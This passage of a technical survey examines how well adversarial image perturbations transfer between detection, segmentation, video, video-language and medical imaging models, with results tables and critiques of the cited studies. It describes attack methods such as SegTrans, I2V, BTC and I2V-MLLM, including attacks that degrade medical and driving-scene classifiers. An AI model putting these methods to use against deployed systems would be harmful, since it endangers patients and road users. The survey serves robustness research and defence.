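| Surrogate | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | FCN, AlexNet | FCN, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 56.8 | 68.9 | 35.7 | 54.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 5.1 | 66.6 | 31.7 | 51.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 55.0 | 7.2 | 34.5 | 43.1 |
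| FCN, AlexNet | 55.6 | 68.6 | 4.0 | 54.1 |
| FCN, VGG-16 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 34.0 | 4.1 |

Perturbations transferred between the two VGG-16 networks lowered the target's score by about 12 points, even though one is a detector and the other a segmentation network. Between the two detectors, which have different backbones, the drop was only about 2 points. Shuffling the rows and columns of a perturbation, which keeps its size but destroys its pattern, removed almost all of its effect. He, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, also found that DAG transfers poorly between segmentation networks with different architectures.

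In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) perturbed photographs using ImageNet classifiers and found no visible effect on Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet or Mask R-CNN. They believe that detectors crop each object before classifying it, and that cropping destroys the perturbation. In one example, trimming an image from 224 × 224 to 223 × 222 pixels changed a classifier's prediction from "tennis ball", the attacker's target, to "golden retriever".

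This is weak evidence against transfer, because Gurbaxani and Mishra show only example images and don't report mAP. Their explanation also doesn't fit the detectors they tested. Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN crop the feature map rather than the photograph, so the backbone still receives the whole perturbation. Two of their three attacks targeted a chosen class, which makes transfer harder, and two looked for the smallest change that would fool the surrogate. Even the "golden retriever" answer was in a sense an error, because the classifier had labelled the clean photograph "Labrador retriever".

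A year later, *Regional Homogeneity* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2019) reported strong transfer between networks with different backbones, from a segmentation network with Xception-65 to a Faster R-CNN detector with VGG-16. The attack passes the segmentation network's gradient through a small network that makes all the pixels in a column change together. After training on thousands of images, the small network produces nearly the same pattern of vertical stripes for any input, which makes the perturbation universal. The stripes lowered the detector's mAP from 69.2 to 31.6, while ordinary FGSM lowered it to 43.1.

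Li and colleagues tested random stripes on an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, but not on the detector. Random stripes raised the classifier's error rate by 14 points, and the trained pattern raised it by 25. Some of the damage to the detector may therefore come from stripes in general.

Perturbation size probably explains much of the disagreement. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value was less than 0.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. FGSM with a budget of 16, the default in *Regional Homogeneity*, makes changes more than 30 times as large. Small perturbations may disrupt only closely related networks, while larger ones can disrupt a wider range. But adding together all four small perturbations in the table lowered the mAP of a detector with a ResNet-101 backbone from 80 to 65, while the most effective one alone lowered it to 74.

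### Dispersion reduction against seven networks

Lu and colleagues ran a much larger test, using the classifiers VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 as surrogates to attack five detectors: YOLOv3, RetinaNet, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. They name three segmentation networks as targets but give results for two, DeepLabv3 and FCN. They used 1,000 images each from COCO and VOC, with a perturbation budget of 16.

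Dispersion reduction, which makes a middle layer's features more uniform, lowered detectors to an average mAP of 12.8 and segmentation networks to an average mIoU of 20.0. The best rivals were TI-DIM on detection, at 16.7, and DIM on segmentation, at 25.9. Both are label-based attacks designed to transfer. DIM randomly resizes and pads the image during the attack, and TI-DIM also smooths the gradient so that the perturbation depends less on exact position.

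These averages exaggerate the advantage of dispersion reduction because it always used 100 steps of size 4, while the averages for the other attacks combine runs with those settings and runs with 20 smaller steps. The next table separates the two kinds of runs for detection. Each figure is the average mAP over five detectors and two datasets.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 | All three |
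|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 23.8 | 41.2 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 13.5 | 29.0 | 19.6 | 20.7 |
| TI-DIM, 20 steps | 15.5 | 23.3 | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| TI-DIM, 100 steps | 11.9 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
| Dispersion reduction, 100 steps | 9.8 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 12.8 |

When the attacks use equal settings, dispersion reduction's lead over the best rival shrinks from 3.9 to 1.9 points in detection and from 5.9 to 3.3 in segmentation. The choice of surrogate makes a larger difference than either gap, since plain PGD with VGG-16 does better than dispersion reduction with Inception-v3.

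The longer runs made PGD more effective against YOLOv3 on COCO. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, PGD lowered mAP to 33.5 after 20 steps and 21.6 after 100, compared with 19.8 for dispersion reduction. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to a basic iterative attack, beat dispersion reduction by lowering mAP to 19.0 in 100 steps. Dispersion reduction lost five of the 30 detection comparisons, all on YOLOv3.

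The method still has an advantage on the other detectors. On SSD, it left an average mAP of 8.8, compared with 13.0 for the best rival at 100 steps. SSD was not among the networks used to choose the layers, so that choice can't explain the lead. Lu and colleagues also report that, on a group of detectors that excluded YOLOv3, 20 steps of dispersion reduction did more damage than 500 steps of any rival.

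They don't list clean scores for COCO and VOC, which makes the size of the damage hard to judge. Their ImageNet test is clearer because it uses relative scores, which start at 100. Dispersion reduction reduced the average score to 7.4 for detection and 16.9 for segmentation. Even PGD with 20 steps and ResNet-152 as the surrogate reduced Faster R-CNN to 10.4 and RetinaNet to 27.6, two of the detectors on which Gurbaxani and Mishra saw no effect.

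There is no noise baseline, but noise is unlikely to cause losses this large. It barely affected segmentation networks in the GD-UAP tests, which used a budget of 10.

### Does transfer follow the backbone or the task?

In the ImageNet test, using a surrogate related to the detector's backbone gave the attacker no clear advantage. Dispersion reduction lowered the score of Faster R-CNN, which had a ResNet-50 backbone, to 1.2 with VGG-16 as the surrogate and 1.3 with ResNet-152. Both scores are so close to zero that any benefit from a related surrogate would be hard to see.

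Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared backbones and tasks more systematically. They used each of six detectors and five instance segmentation networks, all fine-tuned on the driving-scene dataset BDD100k, to attack all the others. They ran PGD for 40 steps with a budget of 16 on 1,000 images. The table gives mAP for some of the results. Swin and PVT are transformer backbones, and GCNet and Mask2Former are segmentation networks.

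| Target | No attack | From Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | From Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | From Faster R-CNN, Swin | From Mask2Former, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 18.4 | 24.7 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 13.4 |
| GCNet, ResNet-50 | 20.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | 31.8 | 17.0 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 22.4 |
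| RetinaNet, PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 18.2 | 18.4 | 24.8 |
| Mask2Former, Swin | 21.0 | 9.4 | 9.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |

Perturbations made with the ResNet-50 version of Faster R-CNN reduce the performance of Mask R-CNN and GCNet, which do a different task with the same backbone, to almost nothing. The Swin version of Faster R-CNN does the same task as the ResNet-50 version but keeps more than half its mAP under these perturbations. Perturbation size can't explain this pattern, because perturbations made with Mask2Former had the same budget and did far less damage.

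The task still has some influence on transfer. Attacks from ResNet-50 segmentation networks left the ResNet-50 detectors with a quarter or more of their mAP, while attacks from the detectors left the segmentation networks with less than a tenth. The two tasks are also closely related, since Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that predicts masks.

The rule that perturbations transfer better between networks with the same backbone fails for the only two networks that share a transformer backbone. Perturbations made against Mask2Former lowered the score of the Swin version of Faster R-CNN only from 31.8 to 22.4, a smaller drop than with any ResNet surrogate. This may be because the attack on Mask2Former was weak, as it left Mask2Former with the highest score of any network attacked directly. In the opposite direction, perturbations made against the Swin detector reduced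 Mask2Former's score to 7.1, but those made against a RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 backbone reduced it almost as far, to 7.3.

These results show that transformer backbones can resist perturbations made with ResNet-based networks, though not completely. They don't show how well ImageNet classifiers would work as surrogates against Mask2Former, because every surrogate was a detector or segmentation network. The detectors that Lu and colleagues attacked with classifiers were all convolutional.

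The effect of the backbone is even clearer in segmentation networks. *SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined four architectures with three backbones and attacked each combination with perturbations made on every other, using a perturbation budget of 8. The table shows mIoU on VOC when the surrogate was an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Target | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | 71.5 | 1.7 |
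| DeepLabv1, ResNet-50 | 58.9 | 1.4 |
| DeepLabv3+, ResNet-50 | 71.3 | 2.3 |
| FCN, ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 6.8 |
| FCN, MobileNet | 53.0 | 10.6 |
| DeepLabv3+, MobileNet | 70.6 | 18.4 |

The attack is nearly as strong on another architecture as on the surrogate if both use the same backbone. Changing only the backbone weakens the attack more than changing only the architecture.

A test on satellite and aerial images suggests that backbones also matter when the perturbation is much smaller. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026) used PGD with a budget of 2 to attack six networks that compare two images of the same place and map how the land cover has changed. The relative loss in F-score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 88% on the surrogate and 4% on the other networks.

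The highest transfer rate was 27%, between two networks with the same transformer encoder, and 13% in the reverse direction. Two networks with related state-space encoders reached 10% and 12%. The remaining pairs averaged just under 3%. Shifting the images by up to one pixel, without any attack, caused losses of 1 to 3%, so most of these perturbations did little more harm than slight misalignment. Yu and colleagues didn't try attacks designed to transfer, and a larger budget would probably have raised these rates.

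None of these experiments separates the effect of a backbone's architecture from that of its pretrained weights, because networks with matching backbones often share pretraining too. Transfer doesn't require identical weights, since perturbations also transferred well between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 in the driving test. A stronger test would compare two detectors with the same backbone architecture, one initialized with ImageNet weights and the other with random weights.

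### Hiding most of the image

Song and colleagues used SegTrans, an attack designed to overcome differences between segmentation networks. These networks use context to correct mistakes, so a visible rider helps a network recognise the motorcycle underneath even if a perturbation has distorted the motorcycle's features. A perturbation that relies on the whole scene may also fit the surrogate's particular way of using context.

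SegTrans therefore computes its gradients from fragments of the image:

1. Divide the image into 16 equal cells.
2. Keep a randomly placed square in each cell and black out everything else.
3. Run this masked image through the surrogate and compute the gradient of the usual segmentation loss.
4. Repeat with five different masks and combine the results to update the perturbation.

After ten rounds, the attacker adds the perturbation to the complete image. In a comparison where the surrogate and target had different backbones, SegTrans lowered mIoU by an average of 52 points, compared with 30 for PGD, 42 for MI-FGSM and 43 for EBAD, an attack that uses several surrogates. Random Gaussian noise lowered it by only 2.5 points, so almost none of the effect comes from noise alone.

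Part of SegTrans's lead may come from larger perturbations within the same budget. Song and colleagues report peak signal-to-noise ratios that correspond to a typical change per pixel value of about 7.6 for SegTrans but only 3.3 for PGD and EBAD, out of a budget of 8. MI-FGSM, at about 6.3, is a fairer comparison, and SegTrans still beats it by 10 points. Without a test using perturbations of equal size, it is unclear how much of that margin comes from the masks.

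### When detection and segmentation disagree

A perturbation can damage two networks without making them give the same wrong answers. Chen and colleagues use this to detect attacks. Their system runs a detector and an instance segmentation network on the same image and counts the objects on which they agree. Two objects match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap with an IoU above a threshold such as 0.5. With M matches, N_d objects from the detector and N_s from the segmentation network, the consistency score is the harmonic mean of M/N_d and M/N_s, which simplifies to

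C = 2M / (N_d + N_s)

Suppose the detector finds 10 cars and pedestrians in a clean image, the segmentation network finds 8, and 7 of them match. The score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 30 objects and the segmentation network 5, with only one match, the score falls to 2/35, or 0.06. The system flags any image whose score is below a chosen threshold.

The best pairs of networks distinguished clean from attacked images with an AUC of 99.9%, where AUC is the probability that a random attacked image gets a lower score than a random clean one. Surprisingly, these pairs had similar ResNet backbones, and perturbations transfer best between such networks. The two networks agree closely on clean images but fail in different ways under attack. For instance, perturbations made against Faster R-CNN caused it to report many more false riders and motorcycles than Mask R-CNN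 did. When the backbones differed, the second network often kept working, and the AUC was lower but still above 85%.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and has both networks' weights. This attacker adds a term that rewards similarity between the networks' candidate objects. The table shows the effect on one pair.

| Attack | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
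|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Detector only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Segmentation network only | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Both, with similarity rewarded | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

Rewarding similarity makes the attack harder to detect but slightly less damaging. Even with a very heavy weight on similarity, the detection AUC was 0.95. That is less reassuring for a car's camera, which processes many images per second, because it can still mean frequent false alarms or missed attacks.

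The defence might work less well against attacks that make objects disappear. Lu and colleagues say dispersion reduction has this effect on both detectors and segmentation networks. If neither network detects any objects, there are no objects to compare, and the consistency formula gives 0/0. The system would then need another way to tell an attacked image from a picture of an empty road.

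## Do perturbations made with image models fool video models?

An action-recognition network takes a short video clip and labels what the people in it are doing, such as "playing basketball". The clip is a stack of frames, often 32 at 224 × 224 pixels. Older designs run an image network on each frame and combine the results over time. Newer ones often use 3D convolutions, whose filters cover several neighbouring frames.

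Image features could matter to these networks for two reasons. Their early filters still have to detect edges and textures, as an image network's do, and some of them start from an image network's weights. GluonCV's *Getting Started with Pre-trained I3D Models on Kinetcis400* explains that I3D, a widely used design, "inflates" an image network and can reuse its weights. In the standard recipe, developers copy each image filter w across N frames and divide it by N, so that the response to frames x₁, …, x_N is

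(1/N) Σₜ w · xₜ

On a motionless clip, the inflated filter's response equals the image filter's response. Suppose the inflated filter spans N = 3 frames and a perturbation raises the image filter's response to a frame by 6. Perturbing one frame raises the inflated filter's response by only 2, while perturbing all three in the same way raises it by 6. This holds only before training on video, which changes the weights.

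### Perturbing a clip frame by frame

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, tested whether an attacker could do without a video model. Their attack, I2V, treats each frame xᵢ as a separate photograph and applies the middle-layer principle to it, minimising

cos(g_l(xᵢ + δᵢ), g_l(xᵢ))

Here g_l gives the features at layer l of an ImageNet classifier, and δᵢ is the perturbation for frame i. The attack takes 60 steps with the Adam optimiser, clips the result to a budget of 16 and puts the frames back in order. Like NRDM, it can't start from the unaltered image, so each δᵢ starts as a tiny constant.

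The targets were three 3D-convolutional designs, each built once with a ResNet-50 backbone and once with a ResNet-101. Non-local adds an operation that connects distant frames, SlowFast processes the clip at two frame rates, and TPN combines features from several layers to handle fast and slow actions. One set of models recognised the 400 actions in Kinetics-400, and another set recognised the 101 actions in UCF-101. Wei and colleagues attacked one clip per action, using only clips that all six models classified correctly. The table gives success rates for two of the four surrogates and for all four together.

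| Target | Kinetics: VGG-16 | Kinetics: ResNet-101 | Kinetics: all four | UCF: VGG-16 | UCF: ResNet-101 | UCF: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-local-50 | 46.3% | 64.5% | 72.3% | 48.5% | 60.4% | 76.2% |
| Non-local-101 | 39.0% | 56.3% | 65.0% | 43.6% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| SlowFast-50 | 59.0% | 77.0% | 76.5% | 39.6% | 57.4% | 62.4% |
| SlowFast-101 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 79.8% | 28.7% | 50.5% | 56.4% |
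| TPN-50 | 70.5% | 90.3% | 88.0% | 32.7% | 71.3% | 75.2% |
| TPN-101 | 59.0% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 21.8% | 61.4% | 52.5% |
| Average | 55.3% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 35.8% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

The other two surrogates, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, averaged 58% and 54% on Kinetics. Dispersion reduction, adapted to video with ResNet-101 as the surrogate, averaged 41% on Kinetics and 20% on UCF-101.

The combined attack minimises the sum of the four surrogates' similarities. It beats ResNet-101 alone by only 3 to 4 points on average and does worse on TPN-101. VGG-16 is the best surrogate against most detectors but a poor one against video models. All six targets have ResNet backbones, which probably favours ResNet-101.

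Wei and colleagues chose the layers, step size and number of steps by attacking video models trained on Kinetics-400, so the attack's settings depend partly on its targets. A second group reran I2V with the released code and closely reproduced the results, with averages within about 1 point of the originals on Kinetics and 3 points on UCF-101.

### How closely do the features match?

Wei and colleagues explain the transfer by a similarity between image and video features. In their supplement, they report cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.38 between the average features of the image and video networks on clean clips, with ResNet-101 the closest match. These figures are hard to interpret because a cosine compares the two networks channel by channel, and there is no reason for the seventh channel of one network to detect the same thing as the seventh channel of another trained separately.

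They also measured how similar the attacked features were to the clean ones at each of the attack's 60 steps. The similarity fell in both the image and the video network, and the two curves had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. But any two curves that fall steadily are strongly correlated. If one fell in a straight line from 1.0 to 0.1 and the other from 1.0 to 0.9, the correlation would be exactly 1, although the second network's features had hardly moved. The success rates are better evidence that the disturbance carries over from the image network to the video network.

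### Breaking up the motion

I2V ignores the order of the frames. Two later attacks use that order, based on the idea that neighbouring frames normally look alike and that a video network relies on this similarity to follow motion.

*Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos* (Wang, Guo and Wang, 2023) makes two changes to I2V. The first blends pairs of frames, so that the combined perturbation (δᵢ + δⱼ)/2 must also disturb the features of the blended image (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2. The second adds a small penalty for similarity between the features of adjacent perturbed frames. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the two together raised average success on Kinetics from 56% to 70%. Most of the gain came from blending, which alone reached 66%, while the penalty alone reached 59%. Across all four surrogates and both datasets, the penalty alone changed average success by −0.6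 to +6.1 points.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, make a universal perturbation for video, called BTC. It consists of 32 patterns, one per frame, which repeat if the clip is longer. The attacker needs only an ImageNet classifier and 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For photograph x and pattern δₙ, the loss to minimise is

Σₖ cos(F(x + ηₖ), F(x + δₙ)) + Σⱼ cos(F(x + δₙ), F(x + δₙ₊ⱼ))

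F gives the classifier's intermediate features. The first sum moves the perturbed photograph's features away from those of the original, using four samples of random noise ηₖ to prevent overfitting. The second compares each pattern with its neighbours up to two frames away. In effect, the attack makes a motionless video whose features change from frame to frame.

The table gives average success rates with a budget of 16. It leaves out SlowFast-101 as a target because one attack used that architecture as its surrogate.

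| Universal pattern | Surrogate | Kinetics-400 | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pattern from a video model | SlowFast-101 | 65% | 34% |
| I2V, made universal | ResNet-101 | 66% | 33% |
| BTC | ResNet-101 | 80% | 55% |

The UCF-101 figures are more informative than the Kinetics ones. Even the least successful pattern in the study reached 38% on every Kinetics model, so almost any pattern of this size may easily disturb those models. The lowest rate on UCF-101 was under 6%.

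Kim and colleagues found that BTC remained about as effective when they shifted it by up to eight frames. Alternating just two patterns also worked about as well, so the attack doesn't need a complicated sequence. BTC's lead over I2V may not come entirely from motion, because BTC also uses random noise during training. But in one test, comparing the pattern with its neighbours helped more than using the same computation for extra noise samples.

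### Is a video model a better surrogate?

An attacker with a video model trained on the target's own dataset should have an advantage. The next table compares image and video surrogates on Kinetics, averaging over the Non-local and SlowFast targets. The BIM and FGSM figures are from Wei and colleagues, and the rest are from Wang and colleagues. BIM is the basic iterative version of FGSM, and TAP is an older transfer attack. "Refined" means a second stage, a variant of ILA, strengthened the change in the surrogate's features.

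| Attack | Surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | TPN-101 (video) | 18% |
| FGSM | TPN-101 (video) | 59% |
| TAP | TPN-101 (video) | 68% |
| TAP, refined | TPN-101 (video) | 83% |
| I2V | ResNet-101 (image) | 69% |
| I2V | DenseNet-121 (image) | 82% |
| I2V with both changes | DenseNet-121 (image) | 84% |

A good image surrogate is about as useful as a good video surrogate. The best video-based attack depends heavily on its refinement stage and on using TPN-101 as the surrogate. When Wei and colleagues used Non-local-101 or SlowFast-101, even refined attacks fell well short of I2V with four image models. DenseNet-121 beats ResNet-101 by 13 points even though the targets have ResNet backbones, so a surrogate's effectiveness doesn't depend only on matching the target's architecture.

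FGSM's results also suggest that perturbation size may explain part of an attack's success. Its single step uses nearly the whole budget, and it does three times as well as BIM. On these four targets it also does better than I2V with AlexNet, SqueezeNet or VGG-16, which averaged 51 to 55%. None of the three studies of image-to-video attacks tests random noise of the same size, so it is unknown how much of I2V's success comes from size alone.

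### Did the targets start from ImageNet?

Wei and colleagues write that they trained their video models "from scratch" on Kinetics-400 and then fine-tuned them on UCF-101. If they started from random weights, I2V works without shared pretraining. But they may have started from ready-made Kinetics versions, which exist for all six models. Kim and colleagues downloaded theirs from Gluon, a public library.

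Public models of the same design can differ in pretraining. MMAction2's *Action Recognition Models* lists an I3D network with ImageNet pretraining, while PyTorchVideo's *Model Zoo and Benchmarks* lists versions of I3D and SlowFast without any pretraining. Non-local is built on I3D, so it may well inherit ImageNet weights, whereas SlowFast often starts from random ones. If shared weights were the main cause of transfer, Non-local should be easier to fool than SlowFast. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, perturbations fool Non-local more often than SlowFast on UCF-101 (66% against 54%) but less often on Kinetics (60% against 76%).

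Running I2V against two existing video models would be a fairly easy way to test how much ImageNet weights contribute to transfer. MMAction2's *Model Zoo Summary* lists two versions of a TPN network with the same ResNet-50 backbone. The version that started from ImageNet weights reaches 76.7% accuracy on Kinetics, and the version that did not reaches 74.2%.

### Video transformers

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability using Dynamic Cues* (Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023) used image transformers to attack TimeSformer, a video transformer. One FGSM step with DeiT-B, an ImageNet classifier, lowered TimeSformer's accuracy on Kinetics from 76% to 58%. With the same surrogate, a 3D ResNet's accuracy fell from 61% to 22%. TimeSformer was the harder target, even though DeiT-B is also a transformer.

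They then gave the image models information about motion. A small added network turns each frame of a clip into one extra input, called a temporal prompt, while the image model's weights stay frozen. Attacking DeiT-B with these prompts lowered TimeSformer to 49% and the 3D ResNet to 20%. A momentum attack using DINO and the prompts lowered TimeSformer to 36%. However, the attacker needs labelled videos to train the prompts, in addition to a public image model.

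*From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attacks the features of an open video foundation model, rather than an image model, to disrupt systems that others have built on it. This is the video counterpart of the attacks on DINOv2, and it also requires the attacker to have the target's backbone or its starting weights.

### Models that answer questions about videos

Video-language models encode sampled frames, translate the features into a form a language model can use, and answer in words. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Video-based MLLMs*, attacked four of these models with a perturbation budget of 16. Plain I2V, using a CLIP image encoder, had a modest effect. Their own attack, I2V-MLLM, uses BLIP-2 as its surrogate and disturbs both the image encoder's features and the translated features that go to the language model. The table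 shows accuracy on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos.

| Target | Clean | I2V | I2V-MLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat-UniVi | 60.9% | 51.5% | 34.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 49.0% | 43.6% | 29.3% |
| VideoChat | 60.2% | 49.6% | 26.1% |
| Video-LLaMA | 53.8% | 46.5% | 17.1% |

Accuracy is a safer measure here than the headline success rate of 58%, which counts only questions the model answered correctly before the attack. A weaker attack called FMM had a success rate of 21% on Video-LLaMA but left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 53.3%. On a second set of questions, one version of FMM had a success rate of 32.5% even though accuracy rose slightly. A success rate of 20 or 30% may therefore be weak evidence that an attack works.

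I2V-MLLM has a much larger effect, but its attacker has two advantages. First, its surrogate model, BLIP-2, shares parts with VideoChat and Video-LLaMA, the two targets that lose the most accuracy. Second, the attack uses captions written from the questions and their correct answers, which a real attacker might not have. Attacks with two other surrogates and no captions still succeeded about 48% of the time on average.

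The attacker doesn't know which frames the target will sample, so I2V-MLLM computes perturbations for 30% of the frames and copies each one to the frames that follow. Without the copying, the attack's average success rate falls from 58% to 33%.

An attack's success is harder to define when the model outputs a free-form description. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026), which attacks models that describe driving scenes, measures how much the attack changes the meaning of the description.

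### Compression

Video sites normally re-encode uploads, but the experiments with I2V, BTC and I2V-MLLM don't test whether the perturbations survive this. Video codecs save space by storing many frames as corrections to neighbouring frames and discarding fine detail. A perturbation that changes with every frame can help an attack confuse a model about motion, but it also takes more data to store, so a codec could remove it more easily. BTC might therefore lose more of its effect than I2V-MLLM, which repeats the same perturbation over several frames. Success rates measured on uncompressed perturbations may overstate the danger to a service that analyses uploaded videos.

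## Do perturbations made on everyday photos fool medical imaging models?

Medical imaging classifiers detect signs of disease in X-rays, retinal images, skin photos or microscope images of tissue. They usually have few classes, often two. Hospitals rarely publish the training images, but the starting weights are often public. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) that developers had made nearly all of the most successful published systems by fine-tuning one of a few ImageNet networks. They warned that this lack of variety could make it easier to build attacks that transfer.

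The ChexNet test applied perturbations made on X-rays to photographs. The reverse would be more useful to an attacker, because photographs are freely available, unlike patients' scans.

### Patterns computed from photographs

Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, used only everyday photographs to make universal perturbations for three medical tasks: distinguishing seven kinds of skin lesion, distinguishing four retinal conditions in OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina), and distinguishing pneumonia from normal lungs in chest X-rays. For each task, they fine-tuned Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 from ImageNet weights. They then built up a single pattern in small FGSM steps, using 100,000 photographs from either ImageNet or Open Images.

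The gradients came from the medical network, so this attacker has the network's weights and lacks only its images. Minagi and colleagues consider this realistic because developers often release medical networks as open-source projects. They didn't test the harder case, in which the attacker has to compute the pattern on an ordinary ImageNet classifier without those weights.

For skin and X-ray images, the perturbation's Euclidean norm could be up to 4% of an average image's. For OCT images, no pixel could change by more than 8% of an average image's highest pixel value, which is at most about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale.

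In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, patterns made from everyday photos changed about 80% of skin labels, 40 to 60% of OCT labels and 50% of X-ray labels. Patterns made from the medical training images changed more labels, while random patterns of the same size changed far fewer than either. The choice of photo collection made little difference.

The X-ray figure reflects a pattern that made the network call most X-rays "normal", whether or not they were. The pattern was made from everyday photographs, about 80% of which the fine-tuned network labelled "pneumonia", so the algorithm could fool it most often by pushing images towards "normal". Half of the test X-rays were normal already, which limits the fooling rate to about 50%. A pattern made from X-rays reversed nearly every answer.

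The targeted results are stronger. The table shows how often the network gave the attacker's chosen answer. The first two columns give the range across the three networks.

| Chosen answer | Random pattern | Pattern from medical images | From ImageNet: Inception-v3 | From ImageNet: ResNet-50 | From ImageNet: VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: ordinary mole | 64–73% | 98–99% | 99% | 96% | 87% |
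| Skin: melanoma | 9–15% | 97–98% | 97% | 96% | 11% |
| OCT: normal | 27–29% | 98–99% | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| OCT: abnormal blood vessels | 25–27% | 99–100% | 99% | 36% | 98% |
| X-ray: normal | 54–56% | 99–100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |
| X-ray: pneumonia | 44–46% | 98–100% | 60% | 75% | 72% |

In most cases, perturbations made on everyday photographs fool medical imaging models nearly as well as those made on medical images. Pneumonia is a harder target than "normal" because the network already labels most photographs as pneumonia, so the algorithm rarely updates the perturbation.

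Minagi and colleagues also trained Inception-v3 on each task from random weights. The next table gives untargeted fooling rates for these networks at twice the earlier budgets.

| Pattern made from | Skin | OCT | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 93% | 75% | 46% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50% | 75% | 22% |
| Random values | 7% | 10% | 0.4% |

Perturbations made from photographs are much weaker on skin images and X-rays when the network was not pretrained on photographs, even with the larger perturbation budget. However, the X-ray network trained from scratch also resists perturbations made from X-rays, so part of the difference is not due to photographs. On OCT scans, perturbations made from photographs work as well as those made from medical images, even without pretraining.

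### A controlled test of shared pretraining

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, tested attacks made without access to the target model's weights. Their surrogate models were also medical classifiers, so the attacker needs medical images. The study is valuable here because it varies pretraining separately from architecture and training data.

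They used three public datasets:

- **Retina:** 88,702 photographs, classified by whether the patient has diabetic eye disease serious enough for referral.
- **Chest X-ray:** 112,120 images with 14 possible findings, plus "no finding".
- **Pathology:** 327,680 patches of lymph-node tissue, classified by whether they contain metastatic cancer.

For each dataset, the team trained four Inception-v3 and four DenseNet-121 networks on the same images. Two networks of each architecture started from ImageNet weights and two from random weights. The team could therefore test every combination of starting weights for surrogate and target, both within and across architectures. They attacked with FGSM and 20-step PGD. The perturbation budget was equivalent to about 2.5, the largest they tested at which the perturbations still looked subtle on all three kinds of image.

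The table gives the target network's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both architectures. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. For X-rays, it is averaged over the classes. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a network that scores every healthy image above every diseased one has an AUC of 0.

| Architectures | Target's starting weights | Surrogate's starting weights | Retina | X-ray | Pathology |
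|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| No attack | Random | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Same | Random | Random | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Random | ImageNet | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Same | ImageNet | Random | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Different | ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | Random | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
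| Different | Random | ImageNet | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Different | ImageNet | Random | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Noise can't explain these losses. When the team shuffled each perturbation's pixels, AUC fell by 0.01 at most at this budget.

On retinal images, attacks transfer much better when the surrogate and target share pretraining. When their architectures differ, a pretrained surrogate lowers a pretrained target's score from 0.94 to 0.24, while a randomly initialised surrogate lowers it only to 0.86. The pretrained target withstands attacks from the randomly initialised surrogate better than a randomly initialised target does, so pretraining doesn't make the target fragile in general.

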